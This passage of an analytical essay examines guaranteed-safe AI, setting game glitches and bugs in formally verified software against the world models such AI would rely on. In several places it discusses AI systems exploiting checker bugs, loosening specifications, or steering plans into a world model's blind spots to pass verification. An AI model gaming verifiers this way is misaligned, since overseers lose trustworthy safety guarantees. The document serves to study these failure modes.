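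This is a good answer to anyone who rejects the approach for making assumptions but prefers another method that also makes them. Making assumptions explicit also lets other people challenge them. But this answer does not refute the argument from the easier case. By that argument, some of the assumptions will be false, however openly the modellers state them. Every rule in *Super Mario Bros.* was explicit in the code, but the programmers apparently did not see that the rules allowed a wall jump.

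### ARIA's change of course

The British funder ARIA has since moved its programme towards a more closed domain. The original plan, published in early 2024, was to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical areas under mathematical guarantees. It focused on controlling cyber-physical systems, in which software acts on physical processes. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple, then the programme's director, wrote that the programme would instead build a general toolkit for mathematical assurance, covering software and hardware, among other things. The leading candidate for a first demonstration was a formally verified firewall to protect connections over the open internet. Power grids, water systems and air traffic control now use the internet for connections that once ran over dedicated wires.

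Ammann, the new director, published a programme thesis in May 2026 that makes cybersecurity the first application. ARIA also cancelled the £18 million part of the programme that would have developed specialized AI systems and moved the money to the toolkit.

ARIA attributes this change to faster progress in AI and dimmer prospects for international agreement, though critics could see it as a retreat from the open world. AI had advanced faster than the programme's designers expected, so Dalrymple thought general-purpose models would soon have many of the necessary abilities without the programme's help. Dalrymple also expected AI to change society sooner, which favoured working on software because it produces results faster. According to Ammann, timely international agreement to deploy powerful AI only behind verified safeguards had become less likely, so the programme would concentrate on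 making society more resilient. AI's growing skill at cyberattacks made that more urgent.

Ammann still wants to reach physical systems eventually. The thesis proposes to move from software to code verified together with models of the hardware, and then to areas such as energy, transport and medical devices. That order runs roughly from the most closed systems to the most open. The programme is due to finish at the end of 2027, so it may not get far enough to settle whether useful guarantees are possible for open domains.

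The comparison with games is closer for the first stage. A firewall is a discrete program, like a game engine. It takes its present state and an incoming message and computes what to do next. Attackers search for inputs that the programmers did not foresee, as speedrunners do, and a firewall does not require a model of pedestrians or the weather. Dalrymple and colleagues give a software example, translating code from one programming language to another, in which the world model consists only of the inputs that the program may receive and what an attacker can and cannot do.

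Glitches are therefore better evidence about firewalls than about models of traffic. But they come from unverified programs, so they mostly support ARIA's case for verifying software. JCog's cartridge swap is more useful to critics of verified software, because it suggests that even a firewall that handles every possible message correctly might fail if it starts with something in memory that its proof assumed would not be there.

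## What a proof rules out and what it leaves

The glitches discussed so far can show which errors a proof would have prevented, but not how often proved software goes wrong, because none of the games came with a proof. People have also searched for errors in programs that did come with proofs.

### Sorting the Mario glitches

Forward and colleagues took their 237 glitches from the Super Mario Wiki. They reproduced all but three of the glitches in the three two-dimensional games. For *Super Mario 64* they relied on existing documentation and videos, because they lacked the skill to perform the tricks. They then classified each glitch by cause, using the public catalogue of software weaknesses and seven categories of their own.

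They attribute 45% of the glitches to timing and state, meaning that the game does things in the wrong order or acts on outdated information. Another 19% come from poor handling of unusual situations, and 18% come from errors with input, numbers and memory, which became much rarer as the series went on.

For a comparison with world models, it is more useful to group the glitches by what somebody would have had to prove to prevent them. A recount of the researchers' figures gives:

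| What would have prevented the glitch | Typical causes | *Super Mario Bros.* | *Super Mario 64* | All four games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A generic proof | Overflowing numbers, access to the wrong memory, uninitialized values | 7 (22%) | 10 (9%) | 26 (11%) |
| A proof of a rule that somebody had written down | Leftover state, wrong order of events, outdated checks, full entity slots | 24 (75%) | 79 (69%) | 177 (75%) |
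| No proof about the code | Badly placed boundaries, correct but surprising behaviour | 1 (3%) | 26 (23%) | 34 (14%) |

A generic proof establishes a property that programmers want in almost any program, such as that no number outgrows its space in memory. Writing one requires no knowledge of the game. In *Super Mario Bros.*, a player who has 128 lives and loses one gets a game over because a number outgrows its space. The 16-bit conversion behind the parallel universes in *Super Mario 64* is the same kind of error.

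The count of 26 is conservative, because general-purpose tools can also catch many off-by-one errors, missing lower limits, wrong starting values, unchecked results, deadlocks and endless loops. Including these raises the total by 21 to 47, or a fifth.

Most of the glitches don't break any general rule of programming. In *Super Mario 64*, Mario can race Koopa the Quick to a flagpole. Mario triggers the race by coming near Koopa, but if he is in the air, the race doesn't start until he lands. A player can shoot Mario from cannon to cannon until he lands at the flagpole, where the race starts and ends with a time of zero seconds. A proof would have caught this only if someone had written down a rule such as "Mario is at the starting line when the race starts".

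One rule can cover many glitches, including some that its writer never imagined. Suppose Nintendo had proved that Mario never passes through a solid surface. When Mario gets stuck in a wall in *Super Mario Bros.*, the game pushes him backwards until he is out. If he turns around just before he enters the wall, it pushes him through to the other side. In *Super Mario 64*, Mario shifts back a few pixels when he puts down a rabbit called MIPS, and the game doesn't check whether this moves him through a door. This rule excludes both errors, although they come from unrelated code in different games and a tester would have had to come across each one separately.

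Given the right rules, a proof could have prevented the 177 glitches in the middle row, but nobody knows how many of those rules Nintendo's programmers would have thought to write.

In the last 34 glitches, the code mostly does what its programmers intended. Twenty involve badly placed boundaries in the levels, such as a wall from which Mario can jump onto the castle roof before he has collected the 120 stars he is supposed to need. Fourteen are odd consequences of reasonable rules, such as Mario getting unlimited coins by destroying Bowser's fire. A proof that covered the level maps as well as the code could rule out some of the bad boundaries, but only if somebody had stated which places are off limits. In a traffic model, a bad boundary would correspond to a mistake in the road map.

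These counts are rough. The researchers inferred causes from what they saw on the screen, and they warn that some of the 29 glitches they classed as mishandled edge cases may have other causes. They could study only glitches that players had found and thought worth documenting. Almost half of the 237 glitches come from *Super Mario 64*, so that game dominates the totals.

### The credits warp

In *Super Mario World* (1990), a player can skip from the first level to the closing credits. The player jumps and throws shells to move objects to exact pixel positions, so that the numbers recording those positions also form the memory address of the credits. An error in how the game loads objects then makes the console jump to that address. A runner called SethBling finished the game this way in 45 seconds without completing a level. At a speedrunning event, a tool-assisted run used similar errors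 to reprogram the game as it ran, turning it into a version of *Super Mario Maker* (2015).

This glitch supports the severity conclusion better than any other, because one small error gives the player control of the whole machine. A proof of memory safety, which shows that a program never reads or writes memory outside the areas meant for that purpose, would have prevented it. Such proofs also matter for guaranteed-safe AI, because a verifier is a program that reads input from an untrusted AI.

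Memory safety doesn't prevent false statements in the world model. Suppose a model of a chemical plant describes 10,000 possible steps, and one is wrong because a valve that closes on command in the model sticks in the real plant. This error doesn't give anyone control of the system. The verifier's results still hold for plans that don't use the valve, but it will also approve a plan that relies on the valve to prevent an explosion, even if the other 9,999 steps are accurate. The error therefore breaks the guarantee that every approved plan is safe, even though it doesn't affect most of them.

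A contradiction in the model would be much worse. In ordinary logic, anything follows from a contradiction, so a verifier working from contradictory assumptions could prove every plan safe. Monniaux and Boulmé (2022) show in *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler* how a typing mistake could cause this in Coq, a program for writing and checking proofs. In their example, someone means to assume that there is a natural number below 10 but types 0 instead of 10. No natural number is below 0, so the assumption is false and every statement becomes provable.

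The remedy they describe is to show that something satisfies the assumption. For a world model, that would mean giving an example of at least one course of events the model allows. A sound overapproximation always passes this test, because it allows whatever really happens.

### Errors around a proved core

CompCert is a compiler that translates code written in the language C into processor instructions. It comes with a machine-checked proof that the instructions do the same as the original code, provided the original has no undefined behaviour (operations to which the C standard gives no meaning).

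Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011), in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, tested compilers for three years with randomly generated programs and reported more than 325 errors. A few were in CompCert, but a passage from their paper, quoted in *a clever way to find compiler bugs* (2019), says that CompCert lacked a whole class of errors they had found in every other compiler. By early 2011 they could no longer make its development version produce wrong code, although they had spent about six years of processor time trying.

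Most of the errors that people did find in CompCert were outside the part the proof covered. The proved part of the compiler produces a list of instructions, and unproved code then prints the list as text for another program to process. Monniaux and Boulmé report that in a version of CompCert for a processor called the KVX, the proof was correct, but the printing code wrote "and" where the list contained "nand", which gives the opposite result.

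Another error was in the description of the processor, which serves as CompCert's world model. The KVX has an instruction that reads memory speculatively and, according to its manual, returns 0 if the address is invalid, so the description gave 0 for every invalid address. But in CompCert an address is invalid once it is past the end of a block that the program has reserved, whereas the processor works with larger pages and may return whatever is stored there. An optimization that relied on the 0 could have been proved correct and still produced wrong code.

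The developers corrected the description by replacing 0 with "undefined", which stands for any value. This change turned an exact but false prediction into a sound overapproximation.

Distributed systems show a similar pattern. In such a system, several computers keep copies of the same data and have to agree on it even when messages arrive late or a machine crashes. Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, examined three with machine-checked proofs, called IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. They found 16 bugs:

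| Where the bugs were | Number |
|---|---|
| The protocols by which the computers reach agreement | 0 |
| The layer that connects the proved code to the network, the disk and the operating system | 11 |
| The specifications | 2 |
| The verification tools | 3 |

The researchers spent more than eight months on the search and looked specifically for protocol errors, but found none in the proved systems. A sample of one year's bug reports from four widely used systems without proofs contained 12 protocol errors. Those systems are much larger and have far more users, so the researchers caution against comparing the totals directly, but finding none in the proved systems is still impressive.

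Many of the 11 bugs in the connecting layer came from false assumptions about the environment. Chapar's algorithm required a reliable network, but its servers communicated by a method that can lose or duplicate messages. A duplicated message could overwrite newer data with older data. In Verdi, a function generated from proved code called itself once for every entry that another server had missed. If that server was more than 500,000 requests behind, the function ran out of memory and crashed. The proof did not account for limited memory, much as the proof of a driving plan might not account for the car's computer overheating.

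The errors in the tools could have had worse effects. The program that managed IronFleet's verification reported success whenever the underlying prover crashed. Because of a packaging mistake, the prover supplied with IronFleet crashed every time it started. Together, these errors could make the tools approve any program, even one that asserted something false.

### Proofs of the wrong statement

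The two specification bugs would have let faulty servers pass verification, though they did not make the current servers misbehave. IronFleet's servers recognize repeated requests and carry them out only once. The specification did not require this, and when Fonseca and colleagues removed the feature by changing seven lines, the program still passed verification. Without the feature, a bank transfer sent twice because of a network fault might go through twice. The developers confirmed the gap but did not consider it a bug, because they thought a specification of this kind need not cover repeated requests.

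In one of Chapar's example programs, a client was supposed to check that if a message about a new photo was visible, the photo was visible too. By mistake, it checked a second time that the message was visible instead. That was always true at that point, so the check could never fail.

Engineers at Amazon Web Services (AWS) had verified a library of basic C functions, using 169 small proofs that covered more than 20,000 lines of code. Priya, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Verifying Verified Code*, spent a year transferring the proofs to other tools. They found no new bugs in the library but several in its specifications. In simplified form, one specification checked a property only if

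a < b − 5 and a ≥ b + 5

No ordinary number satisfies both conditions, so the tool never checked the property and never reported a problem. AWS's measure of how much code the proofs exercised had not revealed this, possibly for years. The researchers found it with vacuity detection, which tests whether each check can be reached. A similar test would be useful for world models, because a plan can also pass verification if the model mistakenly rules out every situation in which the plan would cause harm.

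To save computation, AWS had also replaced some functions with simplified stand-ins during verification. One function deletes an entry from a table and lowers the count of entries by one, but its stand-in left the count unchanged, which hid another specification error. The stand-in was a small, unsound world model because it described a table that could not exist in the real program. After the researchers reported an error in a different specification, AWS reviewed its existing proofs and fixed many similar problems.

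### A payment system and its emulator

Dubray (2026) compared the assumptions of a verification with the outside world in *Can Code Specify a System Precisely Enough to Formally Verify It?*, a July study of the payment system at Dubray's own restaurant in Kirkland, Washington. The till, the card terminal and a payment company must have matching records of whether a customer has paid. Claude models wrote the payment code, and other Claude models audited it.

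The audit used a hand-built model of the code and its surroundings, and a program that explores every state the model can reach. Each of the original checks had at most 103 states. With ordinary failures such as lost messages, the system obeyed all the rules the audit checked. Dubray then added five rarer failures one at a time, and each broke a rule. For example, staff could cancel a payment while the request was still on its way to the payment company. The customer could then tap a card and pay, but the till would record a cancelled sale and no later check would find the charge.

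The audit found seven gaps of this sort. Dubray wrote a patch, checked the model again with all five failures enabled, found an error in the patch and corrected it. The patch was prepared for review but not installed in the restaurant during the study.

The audit could not catch one more error. When the till repeats a payment request, the payment company refuses the duplicate and identifies the existing payment. The till's code looked for the payment's number in a particular field of the reply, which is where the emulator Dubray used in place of the payment company put it. The company's real test service puts the number in a link and in a message meant for people, so the code would not find it in a real reply, and part of the code for recovering from duplicates could never run.

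A single request to the test service revealed this, which no amount of searching with the emulator could have done. Dubray calls the problem a "correlated oracle" because the code and the emulator came from the same author and the same family of AI models, and both contained the same misreading. A fallback kept such payments for later checking, so the main effect was delay. The study covers one system, audited by its creator, and the test used a practice service. But the mechanism matters for guaranteed-safe AI because if similar language models write the world model, the plans and the tests, these could all contain the same error.

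The audit also lacked a rule that only the owner knew. An early patch issued refunds automatically. Dubray removed this feature because the till has no separate permissions for employees, so any of them could have triggered refunds. The patch satisfied every rule in the specification at the time, and a more accurate model of the payment company would not have helped.

### A search that defeated verified neural networks

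In most of these cases, people found errors by reading code and running tests. In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) instead wrote a program that searches for cases where a verifier is wrong.

Their networks classify images, either handwritten digits or small colour pictures. A network gives each possible class a score and picks the highest. For an image *x* whose correct class is known, let

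L(x) = score of the correct class − highest score of any other class

The network classifies *x* correctly if L(x) is positive. It is robust around an image *x₀* if L(x) stays positive for every image that differs from *x₀* by at most ε in each pixel. On a brightness scale from 0 to 1, the researchers used ε = 0.1 for the digits and 2/255 for the colour pictures. A verifier called MIPVerify calculates the lowest value of L(x) among all these images, and if that value is positive, the network is proved robust around *x₀*.

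The proof treats scores as exact real numbers, but a computer rounds after almost every operation. If r(x) is the accumulated rounding error, the computer actually obtains

L(x) + r(x)

This can be negative even if L(x) is positive. The real-number model allows exactly one score for each class, and the computer produces a slightly different one, so the model is not a sound overapproximation of the computer's outputs. The verifier's own calculations also involve rounding.

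The errors are tiny, so random testing would be unlikely to expose them. Jia and Rinard's search works in three steps:

1. Take an image that passes verification and darken it until it only just passes. The search stops when a further change in brightness of less than one part in ten million would make it fail.
2. Use the verifier to find the image within the permitted distance for which the correct class has the smallest lead.
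3. Change small patches of that image at random, by at most 0.0000002 per pixel, and keep each change that reduces the lead. Stop when the computer picks the wrong class, or after 1,000 rounds.

The researchers tried this on 32 images from each collection, with five ways of running the same network on ordinary processors and graphics chips. The search succeeded at least once against every implementation, and in 82 of 320 cases overall (16 of 160 for the digits and 66 of 160 for the colour pictures). The most vulnerable implementation used Winograd convolution, a shortcut that is faster but rounds less accurately, and the search succeeded in half of its 64 cases. Here a shortcut taken for speed did undermine a proof, because the proof had not accounted for it.

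Most of the 238 failures do not show that the network was safe in those cases. Often the verifier ran out of time before the search could get close enough to the boundary. The search succeeded whenever the lead computed after step 2 was below 0.00000083.

The starting images were artificially darkened, but *Getting a-Round Guarantees* (2022) found similar failures for unaltered test images, within the distance that the verifier had certified as safe.

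Jia and Rinard also tested CROWN, a verifier that uses overapproximation and sometimes can't decide. It certified 29 of the 32 original digit images but none of the darkened ones. Because it overapproximates, it rejected the borderline cases that the search needed. This protection failed when the researchers designed their own network, in which one class should always score 0 and its only rival always scores 0.0000001. CROWN certified the network, but rounding could raise the 0 above the rival's score, and the search found inputs that caused this in all five implementations.

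Jia and Rinard argue against compensating for rounding error by verifying the network for a slightly larger ε than needed. Without a proved limit on the error, nobody knows how much larger ε must be. The padded wall needed a proved speed limit for the same reason.

A better method is to track the highest and lowest values that rounding could produce at every step. The result is sound only for the implementation that the verifier assumed, so switching to a faster chip or a different algorithm can invalidate it. These methods try to model the rounding error, but designers can also remove it by restricting the network so that every exact intermediate result is a multiple of some number *s*. If the rounding error is always less than *s*/2, replacing each result with the nearest multiple of *s* gives the exact value that the model assumes.

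### AI systems and proved programs

By 2026, AI systems could do much of this searching. In April, kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* described an attack on a file-compression program whose proof was written in Lean, a programming language and proof checker. According to jmason.ie's 2026 piece of the same title, the author used Claude to test the program heavily. In 105 million runs, the tests found no memory errors in the program itself, but found two bugs. One let an attacker make the program unavailable, which the specification did not rule out. The other was a memory error in the Lean runtime, the supporting code that every Lean program needs.

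In a discussion thread started by bumbledraven (2026), *Lean proved this program correct; then I found a bug*, a commenter complained that the title was misleading because the verified code contained no errors. The complaint is fair, but an attacker can exploit a memory error in the runtime just as well as one in the program.

Errors in the proof checker are rarer and more serious. In August, Brossard (2026) reported in *Lean 4 kernel soundness bug* that a malicious program could make Lean's kernel, which checks every step of a proof, accept a proof that 0 = 1. *AI-Assisted Collatz Conjecture Disproof Fails, Exposing Critical Lean 4 Kernel Bug* describes how an attempt to disprove a famous conjecture about whole numbers exposed a flaw in the kernel. Lean's developers quickly released a corrected version.

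Coq has had about one critical bug a year, according to work that Monniaux and Boulmé cite. They consider this a small risk for CompCert, because its designers would not exploit a bug deliberately and are very unlikely to exploit one by accident without anybody noticing. This argument is weaker for an AI that developers reward whenever the checker accepts its proof, because training could favour any proof that gets accepted, including one that exploits a bug. A second, independently written checker would help, since a bug in one may not exist in the other.

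AI systems can also weaken a specification. In *Specula*, Cheng, Su and colleagues (2026) had AI agents write formal models of 48 open-source systems and used the models to find 249 bugs. These systems did not come with proofs, so the result is weak evidence about proved software. But the researchers warn that an agent told to make a model agree with recorded behaviour may loosen the rules or distort the model until it does. They counter this with two opposing checks. The model must allow everything in the recordings, and it must not reach any state that the rules forbid. They also reproduce each bug in the real code, so that an error in the model isn't counted as an error in the system.

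### Where the errors move

After programmers have proved their code correct, the remaining errors tend to be in the specification, in the code around the proof, in the assumptions about the environment and occasionally in the tools. This is a great improvement for ordinary software. Fonseca and colleagues point out that the parts where they found bugs typically contained only a few hundred lines, which people can test thoroughly. Their testing tools could detect 13 of the 16 bugs.

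In guaranteed-safe AI, the assumptions about the environment are the world model, and for something like city traffic that model would be enormous. A proof about a plan therefore leaves any remaining errors in the model, which is the hardest part to check. If someone also proves that the model is sound, any remaining errors are in the assumptions behind that proof. A firewall is closer to the distributed systems, because its assumptions about the outside world could fit on a few pages.

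The researchers attribute the lack of protocol errors to redundancy. An error survives in proved code only if the code contains a mistake and the specification or the verifier contains another that hides it. If the chance of the first mistake is 1 in 10 and the chance that a second hides it is 1 in 100, the chance of both is 1 in 1,000.

That calculation assumes nobody is looking for a match. To test IronFleet's specification, the researchers also wrote a tool that disabled pieces of code at random and ran the verifier after each attempt. They specified which function to change and how many changes to make, but not which lines. For three functions, the tool needed averages of 18, 377 and 8,015 attempts to find a version that carried out repeated requests and still passed verification.

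## How the strength of the search changes the chance of hitting an error

The tool that attacked IronFleet's specification would probably have found nothing if it had tried each function only once. The danger from an error depends on how hard somebody searches, and safety estimates have to allow for that.

Dalrymple and colleagues estimate that a verified plan of n steps has a (1 − ε)ⁿ chance of being safe, where ε is the limit on the model's chance of error at each step. If ε is 0.001, a plan of 100 steps has about a 90% chance of being safe. Even if errors tend to occur together, the chance of at least one in those 100 steps cannot exceed the sum of the chances at each step, which is at most 10%.

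But ε has to be a limit that holds for the plan the AI carries out. If no plan has a chance of error above ε at any step, the AI can choose any plan and the 90% still holds. Engineers are more likely to have an average error rate. Suppose they compare a driving model with a million recorded steps of ordinary driving and find 1,000 wrong predictions, an average of 0.001. If all 1,000 were on icy bends, the model might be wrong at almost every step of a plan that crosses ice, so engineers can't use the average to guarantee anything about that plan.

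Dalrymple and colleagues state ε as a limit, so their arithmetic is right, and they call the calculation a very simple example. But it is hard to find a limit that covers plans nobody has tried.

### Choosing the best of many plans

Suppose one plan in 10,000 relies on an error in the world model that makes it outscore every honest plan, meaning every plan that does not rely on an error. An AI draws *N* plans at random and keeps the one with the highest score. It ends up with a faulty plan whenever there is at least one among the *N*, and the probability of that is

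1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^N

| Plans compared | Chance that the chosen plan is faulty |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% |
| 100 | 1% |
| 1,000 | 10% |
| 10,000 | 63% |
| 100,000 | over 99.99% |

The model is the same in every row, and the AI knows nothing about the error. It only compares more plans.

Ordinary testing gives little protection against errors that a search can find. Suppose testers run 10,000 random plans in the real world and none fails. By a standard rule of thumb, they can be 95% confident that fewer than 3 plans in 10,000 are faulty. But if 3 in 10,000 were faulty, and faulty plans scored higher than sound ones, a search that picked the best of 10,000 plans would pick a faulty one 95% of the time. To be equally confident that the search would pick a faulty plan no more than 1% of the time, testers would need about 3 million tests without a failure.

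The example is an unfavorable case because the error always produces the top score. If an error has no effect on the score, the best of 100,000 plans is no more likely to be faulty than a random one. For errors of any kind, the chance of choosing a faulty plan is at most *N* times the share of plans that are faulty, because the AI must draw a faulty plan before it can choose one.

One way to reduce the danger is to search less hard. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *New paper* (2015) announced a design by Jessica Taylor called a quantilizer, which ranks plans by score and picks at random from, say, the best 1%. It is meant for cases where the score leaves out something people care about, such as when an AI is scored on the money it makes in the stock market but not on the risk of causing a crash. A quantilizer is at most 100 times as likely as a purely random choice to pick any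 given plan, so it is at most 100 times as likely to pick a faulty one. In the example, that chance is at most 1%, however many plans it compares. However, it will usually miss the best plan that doesn't exploit an error. It also relies on random plans being mostly harmless, which is plausible if they imitate what people already do.

### Reversed preferences

The example assumed that faulty plans with high scores exist. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) examines when a wrong model will inevitably mislead an optimizer, and mentions speedrunning as a case where a poorly chosen approximation compromises safety.

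The paper is about policies, which are rules for choosing an action in each situation. Let J_W(π) be the average total reward that policy π earns in the world, and J_M(π) the average that the model predicts. The model is exploitable if there are two policies, π and π′, with

J_W(π) > J_W(π′) and J_M(π′) > J_M(π)

π is better in reality, but the model ranks π′ higher. For example, braking early for a bend might be better than braking late, while the model ranks braking late higher.

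The theorems exclude cases where all policies are worth the same, either in the model or in the world, and cases where the model ranks every policy exactly as the world does. Every other model is exploitable if the set of policies includes all those that can change their rule over time. The same is true if the set includes some policy together with all small adjustments to it. The set of all fixed policies meets this second condition, and so does the set of all nearly optimal ones, so designers can't prevent exploitation by considering only good policies.

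The proof for these sets compares how the real and predicted values change when a policy changes slightly. If a driver brakes slightly more often on bends, and this raises the real value but lowers the predicted value, the old and new policies are a reversed pair. Avoiding such pairs requires the two values to rise and fall together under every possible adjustment. The researchers show that the model then ranks all policies correctly.

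This is less alarming than the paper's title suggests, because a model counts as exploitable if it has a single reversed pair of policies, even if the two differ by a millionth of a point and no optimizer would ever choose either. The researchers consider small, rare reversals unlikely to matter for safety.

When only a finite list of policies is allowed, every reward function, apart from some degenerate cases, has another that ranks the policies differently without reversing any pair. The researchers show that world models have no such guarantee. Their counterexample has two states and two actions, and a different action earns a point in each state. One policy always earns the point, a second never does, and a third always takes the first action. Whatever a model predicts about movement between the states, the first policy ranks highest, the third ranks in the middle and the second ranks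 lowest. All models therefore rank the policies the same way, so no model has another that ranks them differently without a reversal.

The guarantee fails here, but that does no harm, because no model can mislead anyone about these three policies. A finite list of policies can also be safe because the model's errors are small. If any two policies of different real value differ by at least one point, and the model's estimate of each policy's value is always off by less than half a point, the model can't rank a worse policy above a better one.

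### The safe horizon

The paper also has a result about how far ahead an AI can plan before large reversals become possible. It ignores a reversal unless the world prefers one policy, and the model the other, by more than a tolerance *g*. Each step earns between 0 and 1 point, and later steps count for less, so that the total is worth about *h* steps at full value. The model's error δ is the largest difference, over every state and action, between the probabilities that the model and the world give to what happens next. No reversal larger than *g* can occur as long as *h* is at most

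H = [1 + g + √((1 − g)² + 4g/δ)] / 2

With a tolerance of one point, the safe horizon simplifies to 1 + 1/√δ steps, where δ is the error. An error of 0.001 gives a safe horizon of about 33 steps, and an error of 0.0001 gives 101. Planning about ten times as far ahead therefore requires a model a hundred times as accurate.

The result agrees with Dalrymple and colleagues' estimate. With an error of 0.001 and a horizon of 100 steps, the bound behind the formula allows the predicted and real totals to differ by up to about 9 points out of 100. This is close to the 10% chance of failure that (1 − ε)ⁿ gives.

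The formula also has the same weakness in practice, because δ limits the error for every state and action, not the average error. The emulator in the *Seaquest* case was deterministic, so when it let the submarine sink a few pixels too far into its enemy, it gave a probability of 1 to something that could not happen on the console, and δ was 1. The safe horizon for a tolerance of one point is then two steps, even if the emulator is perfect everywhere else. The formula can't be improved without further assumptions, because in some cases reversals appear as soon as the horizon exceeds *H*, but most models will do better.

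### Rankings and guarantees

These theorems compare two models that each give every policy a single value. A sound overapproximation instead gives a range of possibilities, and a verifier needs only the worst of them.

Suppose a specification requires a plan to be safe with a probability of at least 99.9%. Plan A is actually safe 99.99% of the time and plan B 99.95%. Using a sound but vague model, the verifier can prove only that A is safe at least 99% of the time and B at least 99.9%, so it rejects A and approves B. B is less safe than A, but it still meets the specification. A sound model may rank thousands of plans in the wrong order, but no amount of search will find an approved plan that breaks the specification.

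The theorems therefore do not show that guaranteed-safe AI is impossible. They apply more directly to learned models and to models that experts have audited but not proved sound, where the verifier relies on one predicted probability for each plan. Even in those cases, a reversal threatens the guarantee only if it makes a plan that falls below the safety threshold appear to meet it. If the model ranks a plan that is 99.97% safe above one that is 99.98% safe, both plans still meet a 99.9% requirement.

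### Specifications that a plan can meet in full

To address worries about optimization, Dalrymple and colleagues also want a specification that a plan can satisfy completely, "in order to relieve optimisation pressure". An AI maximizing a score with no upper limit always has a reason to keep searching, but one that only has to satisfy a specification can stop at the first plan that does.

Suppose half of the honest plans and all of the faulty ones in the earlier example pass. The first plan to pass would then be faulty in about one in 5,000 searches, while the best of 10,000 plans would be faulty 63% of the time.

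The advantage disappears if people also want the best plan that passes. A delivery company will want the fastest safe route, and the fastest route that passes may be one where the model wrongly omits a danger. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, analysed the same choice for answers by language models. If a system picks at random among the answers that a checker accepts, its accuracy depends on how reliable acceptance is on average. If it picks the answer with the highest score, then as the number of answers grows, its accuracy comes to depend only on how reliable the very highest scores are. Either method can be better, depending on the case. The company could keep most of the advantage by making speed pass-or-fail too, for example by accepting any safe route that takes less than an hour.

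An AI whose plan fails will normally try again. Let *p* be the share of its plans that are really safe, τ the share of safe plans that the verifier passes, and *f* the share of unsafe plans that it passes because the model is wrong. The share of passing plans that are unsafe is

f(1 − p) / (τp + f(1 − p))

The number of attempts does not appear in this formula. If each plan is a fresh random draw, the hundredth submission is no less trustworthy than the first, given that it passed. More attempts only raise the chance that something passes. The share of safe plans, however, matters enormously. If the verifier passes every safe plan and one unsafe plan in 10,000, the results are:

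| Share of proposed plans that are safe | Share of passing plans that are unsafe |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.01% |
| 1% | 1% |
| 0.01% | 50% |
| 0 | 100% |

*Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) derives the same formula for mathematical reasoning, with a verifier that passes every correct answer. It shows that false passes become more common as the solver gets worse at the task. In the last row of the table, the task is impossible, so the verifier should reject every plan. An AI that submits 10,000 plans has a 63% chance of getting an unsafe one approved, compared with 1% if it is limited to 100.

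Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan found this pattern in programs written by language models (*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, 2024). They let each model retry problems from HumanEval, a set of programming problems with a few tests each, until a program passed, then checked the passing programs against a much larger set of tests. Weaker models produced more programs that passed the first tests but failed the larger set. Some of these models could not have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o even with unlimited attempts, because too many of their passing programs were wrong.

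The researchers also calculated how many attempts a model should make before giving up. They counted a correct program as a gain of one point and a wrong one that passed as a loss of up to eight. Even with no penalty for extra attempts, the best number was often below ten, because problems that take many attempts tend to be the hard ones, on which false passes are common. When a false pass lost more points than a correct program gained, the best number was sometimes zero.

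Stroebl and colleagues make an exception for proof checkers, which they assume never pass a wrong answer. That is reasonable for mathematics, apart from rare bugs in the checker. For a safety proof, *f* is zero only if the world model is also sound. Asking several verifiers that rely on the same model doesn't help much either. Iyengar reports that a third of the wrong answers to one set of mathematics problems were accepted by at least six of eight language-model judges.

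It is also optimistic to treat each new plan as a fresh random draw, because a verifier that rejects a plan can often return a counterexample, which the AI can use to revise the plan. Suppose the verifier rejects a van's route because the van might hit somebody at a crossing. The AI could make the van slow down at the crossing, or it could send the van down an alley where the model contains no pedestrians. Both revisions remove the counterexample, but the alley is safe only if the model is right about it. An AI that is only trying to pass verification has no reason to prefer the crossing, and if slowing down makes the trip longer, it has a reason to prefer the alley. To reduce this risk, its designers can limit the number of revisions or have a person review any plan that passes only after many rejections.

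### Measuring the search in games

All these calculations depend on how rare the errors are. Games seem a good place to measure this, because a program can play a game millions of times and count how often it finds a glitch.

Cook and colleagues began studying this with PICO-8, a program that imitates a simple fictional console. They chose a known trick from the platform game *Celeste Classic*. Spikes in the game kill the player's character only if it is moving towards them, so the character can jump up through them from below, land on the floor among them and jump again. Landing also restores its ability to dash through the air, so it can then dash across the rest of the pit.

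The researchers first tried to build a searching agent into the game itself. They could press buttons from inside the program but could not save and restore the game's complete state, because a PICO-8 game cannot access some of the data about its own execution. They then used an outside tool, which reset the game to a practice room for the trick, played a file of random inputs and scored the result. They kept the search small by including inputs only on every fifth frame. The tool rediscovered the trick after "a short series of runs". A third program could step forwards and backwards by single frames and looked for unfamiliar states. The researchers ran it on three other games without modifying those games, but report no new glitches.

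The paper does not give the number of runs, so the experiment doesn't yield a rate. Even if it did, the rate would apply only to a room designed for practising this trick. Cook and colleagues point out that rediscovering a glitch is different from searching for a new one. To look for another way across the spikes, they would have to forbid the known trick, which is hard because a player can perform it with many timings. They suggest rewarding only faster crossings, or using rooms that nobody knows how to beat.

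A search also can't find glitches that require inputs it isn't allowed to make. PICO-8's six buttons give 64 combinations. Over 50 frames, inputs on every fifth frame allow about 10¹⁸ sequences, while inputs on every frame allow about 10⁹⁰. The trick happened to be possible within the smaller set. In a competition for programs that play a version of *Super Mario Bros.*, each program makes a decision 25 times a second, although the original game runs at almost 60 frames a second. Cook and colleagues note that such a program could not perform a trick that needs an input on one exact frame. Other glitches involve menus that researchers leave out. Speedrunners of *Resident Evil 7* change the frame rate in the graphics settings several times during a run, and Cook and colleagues know of no game-playing AI that has had access to such settings.

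The same problem could affect tests of a world model. If testers let a simulated car change its steering ten times a second, but the real controller can do so a hundred times a second, a test that finds no errors provides little evidence about the plans that only the real controller can carry out.

### Blind and guided search

Counting attempts is a poor measure of the strength of a search, because some searches get much more information from each attempt than others. TASVideos has calculated how far blind search can go. A fast modern processor can simulate about 3.9 million seconds of NES play every second. In a year, it could try every sequence of presses of a single button over 52 frames, less than a second of play. Two more years would add only two frames. If every atom in the universe were part of a computer that ran until the end of the universe, it could try every sequence for about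 11 seconds of play.

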